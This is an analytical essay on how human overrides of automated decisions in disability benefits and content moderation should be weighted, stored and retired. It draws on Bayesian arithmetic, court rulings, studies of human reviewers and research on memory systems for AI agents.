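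Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. These totals do not show repeat removals. A platform that reports 300 reversals may have restored 300 posts once each, or 100 posts three times each. The Colombian cartoon would appear as 210 reversals from 215 complaints. That would look like an excellent appeal system, although one uncorrected bank entry caused all the removals. Distinguishing repeat removals from single ones would require linked records of each user's posts and appeals.

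Meta's reports under the Act also cover account restrictions in each member state and the reasons for them. But the Act does not require platforms to report how many restrictions depended on a removal they later reversed.

A court order can protect a user who posts the same content again. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to restore two users' deleted posts. In one case, it also prohibited Facebook from again deleting the post or blocking the user for it. German courts can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of such an order. The order generally also covers conduct that is essentially the same as what it prohibits, so it should still apply if the post's wording changes trivially.

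The order protects only the user who sued. To comply, Facebook has to recognise the post when he publishes it again, whatever it does with other people's copies. This is narrower than correcting a matching bank, but it avoids the problem of context better than exempting the text for everyone would.

The court's reasoning also limits how long the protection should last. The court accepted that a platform may ban some speech that the law allows, but it objected to Facebook's terms because they did not commit the company to telling users about removals and reconsidering them after hearing the users' side. If Facebook adopted terms that met the court's conditions and then deleted the same post under them, the company could argue that the order no longer applied.

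## How much weight an earlier override should get

A German court can order Facebook to leave a post up, and the company must obey even if its software rates the post as very likely to break the rules. Most overrides don't bind the next decision in this way. A UK tribunal has to consider a claimant's earlier award along with the other evidence, but no rule specifies how much weight the award should get. An automated system needs a more exact weight because it has to combine the override with its own score. The agency can use probability theory to calculate that weight if it knows how reliable its scores and reviewers are.

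### Counting each piece of evidence once

Suppose half of the people in the same position as the woman with the spinal injury are eligible, so her odds of being eligible start at 1 to 1. The fully automated system gives a low score to 20% of eligible people and 80% of ineligible people, and she gets a low score. The *likelihood ratio* of a low score is 20% divided by 80%, or 1/4. Under Bayes' rule, her new odds are her old odds multiplied by this ratio, which gives 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of being eligible.

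Suppose an automated system stops a woman's payment, and a reviewer restores it after she objects. If reviewers find for 90% of eligible people and 10% of ineligible people, the override has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the odds that she is eligible from 1:4 (a 20% chance) to 9:4 (69%).

A year later her records are the same, so the system computes the same low score. If it multiplies her odds by 1/4 again, her chance falls to 36%:

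| Evidence counted | Odds of being eligible | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Low score | 1/4 | 20% |
| Low score and override | 9/4 | 69% |
| The same score counted twice, and override | 9/16 | 36% |
| The same score counted three times, and override | 9/64 | 12% |

A system that stops payments below 50% would now stop hers. The override still multiplies her odds by 9, but the system has counted the score against her twice. Override decay can happen this way even if nobody deletes the override or reduces its weight. A more cautious threshold only delays it. If the agency thinks that wrongly stopping a payment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing one, it should stop payments below 25%, and the woman would lose hers a year later.

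The second score should not change the odds that she is eligible. Unchanged inputs produce the same score whether or not she is eligible, so the second score has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 69%.

This mistake is easy to make because using last year's probability as this year's starting point is sound when each year brings new evidence. A caseworker can make the same mistake without any arithmetic if she treats three yearly warnings based on the same data as three separate signs that something is wrong.

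If the second score came from entirely new and independent records, her chance of being eligible would be 36%. Many reviews fall between that case and one where the system reuses the old records. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. Among people who had a low score last year, 60% of the eligible and 90% of the ineligible would then get another low score. The likelihood ratio is 2/3, and her chance falls only to 60%.

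Double counting can also favour the claimant. If the agency records each continued payment as a new decision in her favour, it may count the original override again every year. Counting it twice raises her chance to 95%, and after a few more years the override would be stuck, because even good evidence of recovery would hardly matter. To avoid both errors, the system could keep the score and the override separate and recalculate her odds from the start at each review.

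The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's 90% and 10% hold for people with low scores. They may not if she sees the score, because it can influence her judgment. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the judges' decisions changed although the underlying predictions did not.

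But such deference does not necessarily weaken an override. Suppose a reviewer accepts the system's result without looking in a random half of cases. She then finds for 45% of eligible people and 5% of ineligible people, so the likelihood ratio of her overrides is still 9. Her agreement with the system, however, loses value. When a careful reviewer upholds a termination, the claimant's odds of being eligible fall by a factor of 9, but when this reviewer upholds one, they should fall by a factor of only about 1.7. An agency that worries about automation bias should therefore be more suspicious of the decisions its reviewers confirmed than of those they reversed.

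### Allowing for real change

The calculation so far assumes that the woman's condition stays the same. If an eligible person has a chance *q* of becoming ineligible in each cycle, and nobody becomes eligible again, a starting probability *p* of being eligible falls to *p*(1 − *q*)^*n* after *n* cycles. With yearly reviews and *q* at 5%, her probability falls from 69% to 66% after one year and 54% after five, and is below half after seven.

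People can also become eligible. If an ineligible person has a chance *r* of doing so each year, next year's probability of eligibility is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. Over many years, the probability approaches *r*/(*q* + *r*), whatever its starting value. With *q* at 5% and *r* at 1%, this limit is about 17%. The agency could then infer almost nothing about the claimant's present condition from a very old override.

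Double counting reduces confidence much faster than this. A fall from 69% to 36% in one year would be justified only if 48% of eligible claimants became ineligible that year. That might be plausible for claimants with broken legs, but not for those with stable spinal injuries.

An agency could reduce an override's weight after each cycle, as time passes, or only when something relevant changes. Counting cycles is the worst of these, because checking somebody more often does not make her recover faster. If a system applies the 5% discount at every weekly check, only 7% of the original confidence remains after a year (0.95^52 ≈ 0.07), and the woman's 69% falls to about 5%. The correct weekly discount for a 5% yearly chance is about 0.1%. (Some software that retrieves stored notes for an AI model also discounts them by age.)

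Reducing the weight with time avoids this problem, but the rate has to suit the condition. One rate for all claimants would be too fast for an amputation and too slow for a hip replacement. An emerging recommendation of the Timms Review (2026), a UK government review of PIP, would end award reviews for people with lifelong or degenerative conditions who are not expected to improve. This treats *q* as almost zero for those conditions. A degenerative condition does change, but its worsening does not undermine an earlier decision to pay.

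The third rule keeps the weight unchanged until there is evidence of a relevant change, as the US medical improvement standard broadly does. Suppose the woman has an operation that makes 60% of eligible patients ineligible. Her chance of being eligible falls at once from 69% to 28%, a sudden drop that a gradual discount would miss. The rule's weakness is that the agency may not notice a change. Someone who recovers slowly at home may never have an operation or other event that appears in the agency's records. A slow discount for time can address this risk if a low estimate leads the agency to ask the person for new evidence before it stops the payment.

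The four reasons for an override therefore call for different rules:

| Reason for the override | How its weight should change |
|---|---|
| The data were wrong | The correction keeps its full weight, and the system recalculates the score without the false record |
| The model or rule was wrong | No loss with time, but the override ends when the agency fixes the rule |
| The system lacked evidence | Falls with time at a rate that suits the evidence, or ends on a stated date |
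| The reviewer judged the same facts differently | No loss until a relevant fact changes or another reviewer reconsiders the judgment |

In the first two cases, the override also affects how much weight the score should get. If a stranger's wages caused the woman's low score, the score should not count against her even once. After the override, the odds that she is eligible would then be 9 to 1, or 90%, unless other records also suggest that she is ineligible. If the model mistakes a lack of hospital visits for recovery, a low score based on that mistake is no evidence of whether someone with a stable injury has recovered. A system that records only that the woman won would keep counting the bad score at full weight.

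A disputed judgment is harder to handle because a second reviewer may disagree with the first. If the two are equally reliable and independent, their findings cancel out, which leaves the woman at 20%. The model's score would then settle their disagreement, even though the first reviewer had already considered and rejected it. The second reviewer should therefore explain what is wrong with the first one's judgment, not just record a different conclusion.

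### Why tribunals reverse disability decisions

Data on successful Personal Independence Payment (PIP) appeals in the UK suggest that the evidence behind an override is often not recorded in any data field. These appeals reverse human decisions, but any automated system that later used the results would often lack that evidence too.

The website rightsnet (2022) reported the main reason the Department for Work and Pensions recorded for each successful appeal. In 2021, the reason in 59% of these appeals was that the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. It was convincing oral evidence in 32%, new written evidence in 1% and something else in 7%. In February 2024, a minister gave the UK Parliament figures that revised the 59% to 60%. For the first nine months of 2023, they show 56% for a different conclusion, 37% for oral evidence and 1% for written evidence.

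Written evidence mattered more in 2016, when it was the main reason for 15% of successful appeals and a different conclusion on the same facts was the main reason for 18%. The department has since given its staff more time to ask claimants for evidence before deciding, which may explain part of the change. The department records only one reason per appeal, so new written evidence may also have helped in cases counted under another reason.

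Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence DWP already held* repeats a claim by the advice website Benefits and Work that 91% of the successful claimants won without any new evidence. That claim is too strong because it assumes that oral evidence is never new. A claimant who tells the panel that she needs 20 minutes to put on her socks may be giving it a fact that isn't on her form.

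For the next review, however, the two main reasons have much the same effect, because neither a claimant's answers at a hearing nor a panel's different view of an old report necessarily adds a document to her file. The tribunal may explain its reasoning in its written decision, but the department told JUSTICE that the short decision notices often lacked enough information to show why an appeal had succeeded. Officials who attend hearings report back, but a minister told the UK Parliament in January 2024 that they do so case by case and only locally.

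This is a good reason to give weight to the result of an appeal, even without the reasons. The result is a poor substitute for the reasons, but it may be the only trace of them. If the next review discards the result and looks only at the documents, it loses both the oral evidence and the tribunal's judgment.

Prager is more critical of the tribunals in *Lapse of Judgment?*, a 2025 report for the think tank Policy Exchange. He argues that appeals have become a second assessment and that tribunals should go back to checking whether the first decision was correct on the evidence provided. The 59% fits his view that tribunals often reassess eligibility, but it doesn't show whether their assessments are better or worse than the department's.

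Prager wants tribunals to be free to assess a claimant's present entitlement at renewal without looking for an improvement. But he would also keep "a presumption that existing awards continue unless compelling evidence justifies a change". Under the leading UK decision, an earlier award creates no such presumption, so this would give claimants more protection than they have now. In the Bayesian calculation, a presumption means starting with odds better than 1 to 1. If the presumption rests on the earlier award, the system should not also count that award as separate evidence.

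### How reliable overrides are

The override in the example carries a lot of weight because the reviewer is very accurate. If she ruled in favor of 80% of eligible people and 20% of ineligible people, her override would raise the woman's chance of being eligible to only 50%. If those rates were 60% and 40%, the chance would rise to only 27%, and the agency would be right to doubt the override from the start.

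An appeal success rate cannot supply these figures, because nobody knows which claimants were really eligible. Researchers have learned more from child protection and bail, where later events provide a rough check on decisions. In the studies below, software advises the people who make the final decision.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A tool scored each family's risk from 1 to 20, and hotline workers decided whether to investigate. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the most serious cases. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which let the researchers test whether workers noticed.

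Workers often recognized when the tool's score was wrong. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

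However, an override of a mandatory flag was only weak evidence that the flag was wrong. Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken flags, about 1.3 times the 34% rate for all flags. The study also defines a mistake by what the tool should have displayed, which may differ from the actual danger to the child. And the workers could find the fault by checking the original records, which a reviewer who sees only a score could not do.

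Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about bail judges in a large US city. For each judge, they compared how often released defendants missed court or were arrested again with an estimate of how often this would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Using the same share prevents a lenient judge from looking inaccurate merely because she releases more people. They used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done.

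When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The journal version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 has the same main findings.

With a similar mixture of reviewers, an override would be weak evidence that the woman with the spinal injury is eligible. Suppose 10% of reviewers are as good as hers and the other 90% decide by tossing a coin. Together they find for 54% of eligible people and 46% of ineligible people. An override from an unknown reviewer then raises the chance that she is eligible from 20% to only 23%.

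Good reviewers would be hard to identify from their overrides, because the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the worse ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

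The better group may be very small. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the study covered 62 judges, so 10% is about six people. A judge's behaviour also changes over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

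Another bail study favours the human. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, but following the tool in every case would probably have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. An earlier analysis of this experiment covered only one judge, who may have been better than most.

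The most recent large experiment, Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), also supports human discretion. It covered 4,681 children reported to a child protection agency in Colorado. Teams of about five workers could see an algorithm's risk score for a randomly chosen group of families. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the scores probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to infer this because the experiment had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

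These teams had an important advantage because they used the current allegation and the tool did not. The bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but most used it badly, so extra information alone does not make an override reliable. Team discussion may help people identify which information matters, though the Colorado experiment was not designed to test this.

Benefit appeals differ from all of these settings. A PIP panel usually has a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability. It decides whether somebody met the conditions at a particular time, whereas a bail judge predicts what a defendant will do. Both differences should make an override more reliable, but nobody has measured by how much. An agency could estimate this roughly by asking a second panel to decide a random sample of appeals, both won and lost, without seeing the first result or the model's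 score.

The agency should then set weights by type of case rather than by reviewer. Most reviewers decide too few comparable cases for the agency to estimate their individual reliability precisely. A claimant who won her appeal also should not lose her benefit because the agency later came to distrust the reviewer who heard it.

### A floor under later decisions

An earlier decision can also protect a person without counting as evidence. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) proposes that a new decision should never be much worse for somebody than an earlier decision about a similar case. Gupta and Kamble compare this to the way courts follow precedents.

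They express each decision as a number *x* between 0 and 1, where a higher number is better for the person. If case *s* came before case *t*, their condition is:

*x*(*t*) ≥ *x*(*s*) − *K*(*t* − *s*) × *d*(*s*, *t*)

Here *d* measures how different the two cases are, and *K* sets how much a given difference may lower the decision. *K* can grow with the time between the cases. Suppose an earlier case received 0.8 and the new one differs by 0.1. If *K* is 1, the new decision must be at least 0.7. If *K* has risen to 3 after five years, it must be at least 0.5.

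When two cases are identical, *d* is zero, so the floor stays at 0.8 however large *K* becomes. Time therefore weakens an earlier decision only for cases that differ from it. If the woman's later file counts as a new case, the condition works much like a rule that requires a relevant change, and repeating the old score cannot lower the floor. If the agency either pays a benefit in full (1) or refuses it (0), an override in her favour keeps the payment going as long as *K* × *d* is less than 1.

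The floor depends on how the agency measures differences. If it treats a year without a hospital visit as a large difference, the earlier override no longer sets a floor, and the old mistake recurs. Gupta and Kamble want the measure to be public so that people can challenge such choices.

The condition also applies to other people, so the woman's neighbour with the same injury and records would have to receive the benefit too. This removes the unfairness of helping only the person who appealed, but it multiplies the cost of a mistaken override. If 200 people have identical files, one lenient reviewer could commit the agency to paying all of them.

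A floor is especially disadvantageous when an institution is still learning which decisions work. Gupta and Kamble measure the disadvantage as *regret*, the value lost compared with the best fair rule chosen with full knowledge. They first consider a stricter condition, under which later decisions about similar cases can't be much worse or much better than earlier ones. The institution then has to keep repeating an early mistake forever, so regret generally grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

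With a floor alone, decisions can still improve. The paper's method, Cautious Fair Exploration, starts with low decisions for everyone and raises them once it has learned enough. The paper's example is a bank in a new market that does not know whether younger or older applicants are more likely to default. The bank lends everyone a small amount and later offers larger loans to the group that repays. But small loans may reveal little, because few people of any age default on them.

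Over *T* decisions, regret grows at most in proportion to *T*^(*M*/(*M* + 1)) × log *T*, where *M* describes how quickly decisions become less informative as they get smaller. If small decisions are still informative, *M* is 0 and regret grows only with log *T*. If *M* is 1, regret grows roughly with the square root of *T*. In one artificial example, a single full-sized decision would reveal the truth, so without a floor total regret is at most 1. With a floor and *M* at 1, it would be on the order of 100 after 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

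A floor does not always add so much regret. Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, studied problems in which the loss from a decision changes smoothly and has a single minimum. For two groups of people, their method learns almost as fast with a floor as the best methods do without one, although it has to approach the best decision slowly because it cannot go back if it overshoots. Under weaker assumptions about the loss, the floor does slow learning, and regret grows with *T*^(3/4) instead of *T*^(2/3). Over 10,000 decisions, that is roughly 1,000 instead of 460, again ignoring constants.

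Salem and colleagues also describe rules that compare a decision only with those of the past *k* periods. Such a rule would not let an override expire if the agency reviews the benefit every year, because each continued payment would count as a recent decision and renew the floor. For the override to expire, the agency would have to count the *k* periods from the override itself.

Starting low is also much harder to defend for disability benefits than for loans. The first claimants would receive too little while the agency learned, and they would have no grounds for complaint under the condition, because it compares them only with earlier claimants. A floor could make reviewers more cautious, because if every favourable override binds the agency in all similar cases, managers have a reason to discourage reviewers from granting the first one.

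## Storing overrides where the next decision will use them

Even an override with the right weight has no effect if the system doesn't read it before deciding again. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of memory software for AI agents, found this fault in a system called Graphiti. When a new fact replaces an old one, Graphiti marks the old one as invalid, but its default search ignores the mark. A benefits agency would make the same mistake if it recorded successful appeals in a case-notes system that isn't used in the yearly review.

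There are at least four ways to bring an override into the next decision:

| Design | What the system stores | When it reads it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | A finding, with its scope, reason, evidence and end | Before the model runs | The rule covers too much or too little |
| Input feature | A field such as "won appeal in 2026" | While the model computes its score | Other inputs outweigh it |
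| Retrieved precedent | The earlier case and its decision | When a search finds it | The search misses it, or the model ignores or misreads it |
| Correction state | A few dozen numbers for each person | After the model has scored the options | Nobody can tell what the numbers mean or when they should expire |

### A binding rule

Suppose the system stopped the payment of the woman with the spinal injury because she had not been to a hospital, and she won her appeal. The agency could store this rule:

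```
rule:
  scope:             this claimant, yearly disability review
  finding:           "not recovered"
  reason:            a stable spinal injury needs no hospital visits
  evidence:          appeal decision, surgeon's letter
  change condition:  a medical finding since the appeal shows improvement
  review date:       1 March 2029

before each review:
  if the change condition is true:
      send the case, reason and evidence to a reviewer
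  else:
      set the finding to "not recovered"
      let the model check earnings and the other conditions
      if the review date has passed:
          ask a reviewer whether to keep the rule
```

The rule settles one finding and leaves the rest of the review unchanged. If it simply required the system to continue the payment, the payment would continue even when there was evidence that she had gone back to full-time work. The rule doesn't expire automatically on its review date, because a backlog of reviews could then stop her payment without anyone deciding to stop it.

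The change condition is the hardest line to write because the software must be able to test it. The software can easily detect a code for an operation, but not an improvement that a doctor describes in a letter. The agency could have a person or a language model read incoming letters. It could also treat every new medical document as a possible change, which is safe for the claimant but creates a lot of work for reviewers.

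If the agency corrects false data instead of adding a rule, it also has to fix any conclusions the system drew from that data. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this on the stored memories of AI agents. After a fact was corrected, 90.7% of later answers were right if an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% were right if it was removed. So deleting a stranger's wages would not be enough if the claimant's file still contained a note that she works full time.

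### An input feature

A binding rule is too strong for an override that the agency only partly trusts. The agency can instead give the override to the model as one input among others. The override's weight can come from the Bayesian calculation, or the model can learn it from past cases.

If an override is stored as one input to a model's score, other inputs can outweigh it, sometimes for bad reasons. Suppose a model adds up points and stops a person's payment if the total is below zero. The override adds 2.2 points, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. The model subtracts one point each for a year without a hospital visit, without physiotherapy and without a new prescription. The total is −0.8, so the payment stops. But all three gaps in the person's records have the same cause, a stable injury, which the model has counted three times.

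A field also leaves out most of what the reviewer decided. A "won appeal" field has the same value for a claimant whose file contained a stranger's wages and for one who lost a leg. Adding fields for the date and a reason code would help, but an explanation of why missed hospital visits don't matter won't fit in one.

### Retrieved precedents

A language model can read the explanation itself if the system finds it and includes it in the model's input. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues built an early memory of this kind in *Learning to Repair* (2021). A model that was not retrained wrote plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see an alligator at the zoo, and sometimes put the steps in the wrong order. When a user gave advice ("Get in a car before driving"), the system stored it with the faulty plan. If the model later wrote a similar plan, the system retrieved the advice and a second model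 turned it into a correction.

On 72 reworded versions of earlier cases, the system produced exactly the right correction 16.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a model without the memory. Its accuracy depended heavily on finding relevant advice. In a separate test, the second model was right 38% of the time with advice about the plan it was given and 3% with advice about a different plan.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, store whole decisions instead of advice. Their system, iRAG, starts with an empty store and adds each request together with the final decision on it. When a new request arrives, iRAG measures how similar it is to each stored one, ignores any with a similarity below 0.7, and gives the language model the five records with the highest scores:

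score = similarity × λ^(number of records added since)

If λ is 1, age makes no difference. If it is lower, every new record reduces the score of all the older ones.

The exponent counts newer records, not time or changes in anybody's life. If λ is 0.99 and the agency has stored 300 decisions since the woman won her appeal, her record keeps only about 5% of its weight (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), even if none of those decisions concerns her. Her precedent then scores 0.05 even when her new file is identical to the old one, while a stranger's case scores 0.7 if it is the newest record and barely passes the similarity test. Her precedent falls below 0.7 after only 36 newer records, which an office making 300 decisions a day would store in about an hour.

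The old record stays in the store, and the model still receives it if fewer than five others score higher. But disability reviews resemble one another, so a busy agency will usually have plenty of recent records that could outrank it. The agency could avoid this by looking up the claimant's own overrides by her claim number and using the ranked search only for other people's cases.

Another risk is that iRAG could keep its own decisions as precedents after an appeal overturns them. At first a person decides every case, and the system compares its answers with hers without showing them to her. Once they agree in more than 70% of comparisons, it starts to show her when it disagrees. Above 80%, it decides alone unless it finds too little evidence. It then stores its own decisions as precedents, with the same status as human ones. If an appeal body reversed one of them months later, iRAG could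 add the new decision, but its algorithm has no step that removes the old one.

### What decay did in the iRAG tests

Mazzoni and Failla tested iRAG on 2,000 invented customer-support tickets, spread over four quarters. In each of the last three quarters, 10% of the tickets in one version of the test and 40% in the other repeated an earlier question whose correct answer had changed after a software release. When they used decay, they set λ to 0.99861, which halves a record's weight after about 500 later records.

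A program simulated all the users: a chief executive who was always right, an expert who was reliable on one topic, and an intern who answered changed questions with the previous quarter's answer. These users accepted iRAG's objections only when a separate call to the same language model that iRAG used judged the objections correct, so the judge was not fully independent.

The table gives the percentage of final answers that were wrong. "Simple retrieval" uses the same kind of store but decides alone from the second quarter on, except during periods of review by the chief executive and in cases with too little evidence.

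| Tickets | People alone | Simple retrieval | iRAG without decay | iRAG with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% version, all | 11.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 10% version, unchanged answers | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 10% version, changed answers | – | 31.7 | 34.1 | 25.2 |
| 40% version, all | 17.2 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| 40% version, unchanged answers | – | 7.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 40% version, changed answers | – | 28.5 | 25.5 | 22.9 |

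Decay reduces outdated answers to changed questions, which resemble stuck overrides, but adds errors on unchanged questions, which resemble lost overrides. In the 10% version, it prevented about 12 or 13 errors on changed questions but caused between 43 and 49 on unchanged ones. In the 40% version, the two effects nearly cancelled out. An agency whose claimants mostly have stable conditions should therefore use very little decay, or none.

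Even with decay, iRAG got more than a fifth of the changed questions wrong. Marking the outdated records as replaced would address the cause directly, but somebody has to know which records are outdated. The results may also be too favourable, because the simulated chief executive answered at least 40% of all tickets, including the first 500, and no agency starts with a store of 500 precedents that are certain to be correct.

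### Whether the model follows the precedent

The model may not follow the right precedent even after the system has found it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using 65 borderline refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased versions of real companies' and agencies' policies. They showed a model each request next to three near-copies and changed only the decisions recorded for the copies.

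Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 23 for GPT-6 Luna. It had no clear effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, and in one of two tests GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions. An override stored as a precedent could therefore persist with one model and have no effect on a larger one from the same company.

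Models that follow past decisions also follow wrong ones. When Yao and colleagues reversed every past decision in a searchable store, DeepSeek's answers moved 25 points towards the reversed decisions. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced their influence by about a quarter.

Other people's successful cases can harm a claimant. With the recorded decisions removed, approval rates for all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower when requests appeared next to cases that deserved approval than when they appeared next to cases that deserved denial. DeepSeek called it a minor inconvenience that a guest's rented flat ran out of hot water after ten minutes, when the request appeared next to stays with no running water at all. The woman's injury might likewise look mild beside the file of a claimant who cannot leave her bed.

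Her own earlier file is a much better precedent because it is nearly identical to the new one. For DeepSeek, the recorded decisions had an effect of about 40 points when the precedents were near-copies of the same request, but only 6 points, which could be chance, when they were copies of another request under the same policy. This is another reason to look up a person's own overrides first.

### Turning corrections into instructions

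An agency can also store instructions based on old cases so that the model doesn't have to interpret the cases themselves. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) uses a language model to turn each series of corrections into a short instruction. The system links the instruction to the person who made the corrections and to a trigger, the step at which the instruction would have prevented the mistake. For example, if a user has corrected how an agent searches a database, the agent receives the instruction just before its next search.

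In a test with 71 scenarios, agents with these instructions scored 95% for following earlier corrections. Agents that received excerpts from old sessions scored 55%, and agents with no memory scored 10%. The instructions were only about a tenth as long as the excerpts.

Most of these scenarios test whether a user's correction to the agent's work on one company carries over to another. But an override based on one claimant's surgical letter should not carry over to another claimant. The system averaged 96% in the scenarios about scope, though only 65% in the worst of them. Vahdat and Vaezipoor warn that applying an instruction where it doesn't belong can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

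Adding a one-sentence reason to each instruction did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them slightly. The model sometimes evaluated the reason and then disregarded the instruction. An agency should still store the reason for its reviewers, but leaving it out of the model's input may work better.

Telling a model only that it was wrong often isn't enough. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 cases in which a clinical AI system had made its first error about a patient. Rejecting the decision and telling the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors. A correction that stated the problem, the right action and the rationale resolved 73.6%, although the test can't show how much the rationale contributed. A new potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30.2% of these full corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. An agency that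 corrects one finding should therefore also check the decisions that follow.

### Conflicting and temporary corrections

When two instructions conflict, the system in *Decision Context* applies the one from the current user. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, it applies the instruction supported by the most corrections, or neither if there is no majority. Favoring the user's own instruction makes sense for analysts who want their reports in different formats, but in a benefits agency it would make a claimant's payment depend on which caseworker opened her file.

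For overrides, the authority of the decision-maker and the reason for the decision are better guides than the number of people who agreed. Going by the majority would let five routine reviews outweigh a court's decision. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) gives an example of misleading repetition. Many runs of an AI agent had produced the same guideline for reading search results, which was to continue until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was five, so it stopped after the first page.

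Favouring the newest record is also risky. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes conflicts where the facts have changed from those where the earlier record was wrong and those where both records are right in different contexts. If an employer sends the stranger's wages again, the false record is the newest one, and favouring it would bring the error back.

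*MoM* (2026) proposes separate operations for replacing a record, adding an unresolved alternative, marking a record as wrong and revoking it. In its example, a client raises a budget from $30,000 to $50,000 and later says the increase was a mistake. Software that has overwritten the first figure cannot restore it. An agency would have the same problem if a higher tribunal set aside an override and nobody had kept the decision it replaced.

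Labels alone may not prevent a stuck override. *STALE* (2026) found that language models can recognise an outdated fact when asked about it directly, yet still act on it when a user makes a request as if it were still true. For example, a caseworker who asks for next month's payment letter assumes that the claimant still qualifies.

Some corrections should not last at all. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, looks for corrections in recent conversations and sorts them by how long they should apply:

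- **Temporary:** the system doesn't store the correction as a lasting memory. An example would be sending one letter to a claimant's sister while the claimant is in hospital.
- **Specific to a situation:** the system stores it with the conditions under which it applies, such as ignoring missing hospital visits if an injury is stable.
- **Long-term:** the system stores it as a lasting fact or preference, for instance that certain wages belong to somebody else.

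The published benchmarks test abilities such as recalling long conversations and resolving contradictory facts, but not how accurately it sorts them. In the contradiction test, the latest statement counts as correct even if it is false.

For a formal override, the reviewer can enter how long it should last. Automatic sorting is more useful for a caseworker's passing remarks to an AI assistant, as long as the result changes what the assistant has stored. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that editing an assistant's saved notes worked better than taking back a false claim in conversation.

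### A small correction state for each person

*Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores at most 324 bytes of numbers for each user, rather than past cases or instructions. A fixed model scores a list of options and picks one, and the user either accepts it or chooses another. The system then updates the user's numbers, which adjust the model's scores the next time.

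The main update works as follows. A list of 32 numbers, *r*, describes each option, and another list of 32 numbers, *μ*, belongs to the user and starts at zero. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and adds the total to the option's score. When the user replaces one option with another, *d* is the difference between their lists, and the system changes *μ* to *μ* + *τd*, where

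*τ* = min(1, shortfall / ‖*d*‖²)

and ‖*d*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *d*. The shortfall is the number of points the preferred option still needs to lead the rejected one by 1.

Suppose the model gives "comedy" 2.0 points and "drama" 1.5, and the user replaces comedy with drama. Drama is half a point behind and should be a full point ahead, so the shortfall is 1.5. If ‖*d*‖² is 2, *τ* is 0.75, and the update raises drama by the full 1.5 points relative to comedy. If drama had already led by a point, *μ* would have stayed the same. The correction also raises the scores of options that resemble drama.

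The system keeps a second list of this kind and a count of how often the user has chosen each option. It combines the two sets of scores and gives more weight to whichever has better predicted that user's choices.

TCPA-Bench, the benchmark that comes with the system, counts a correction only if it improves later decisions. The system has to make each choice before it receives the user's response, so the response can affect only later choices. Overrides should be tested the same way.

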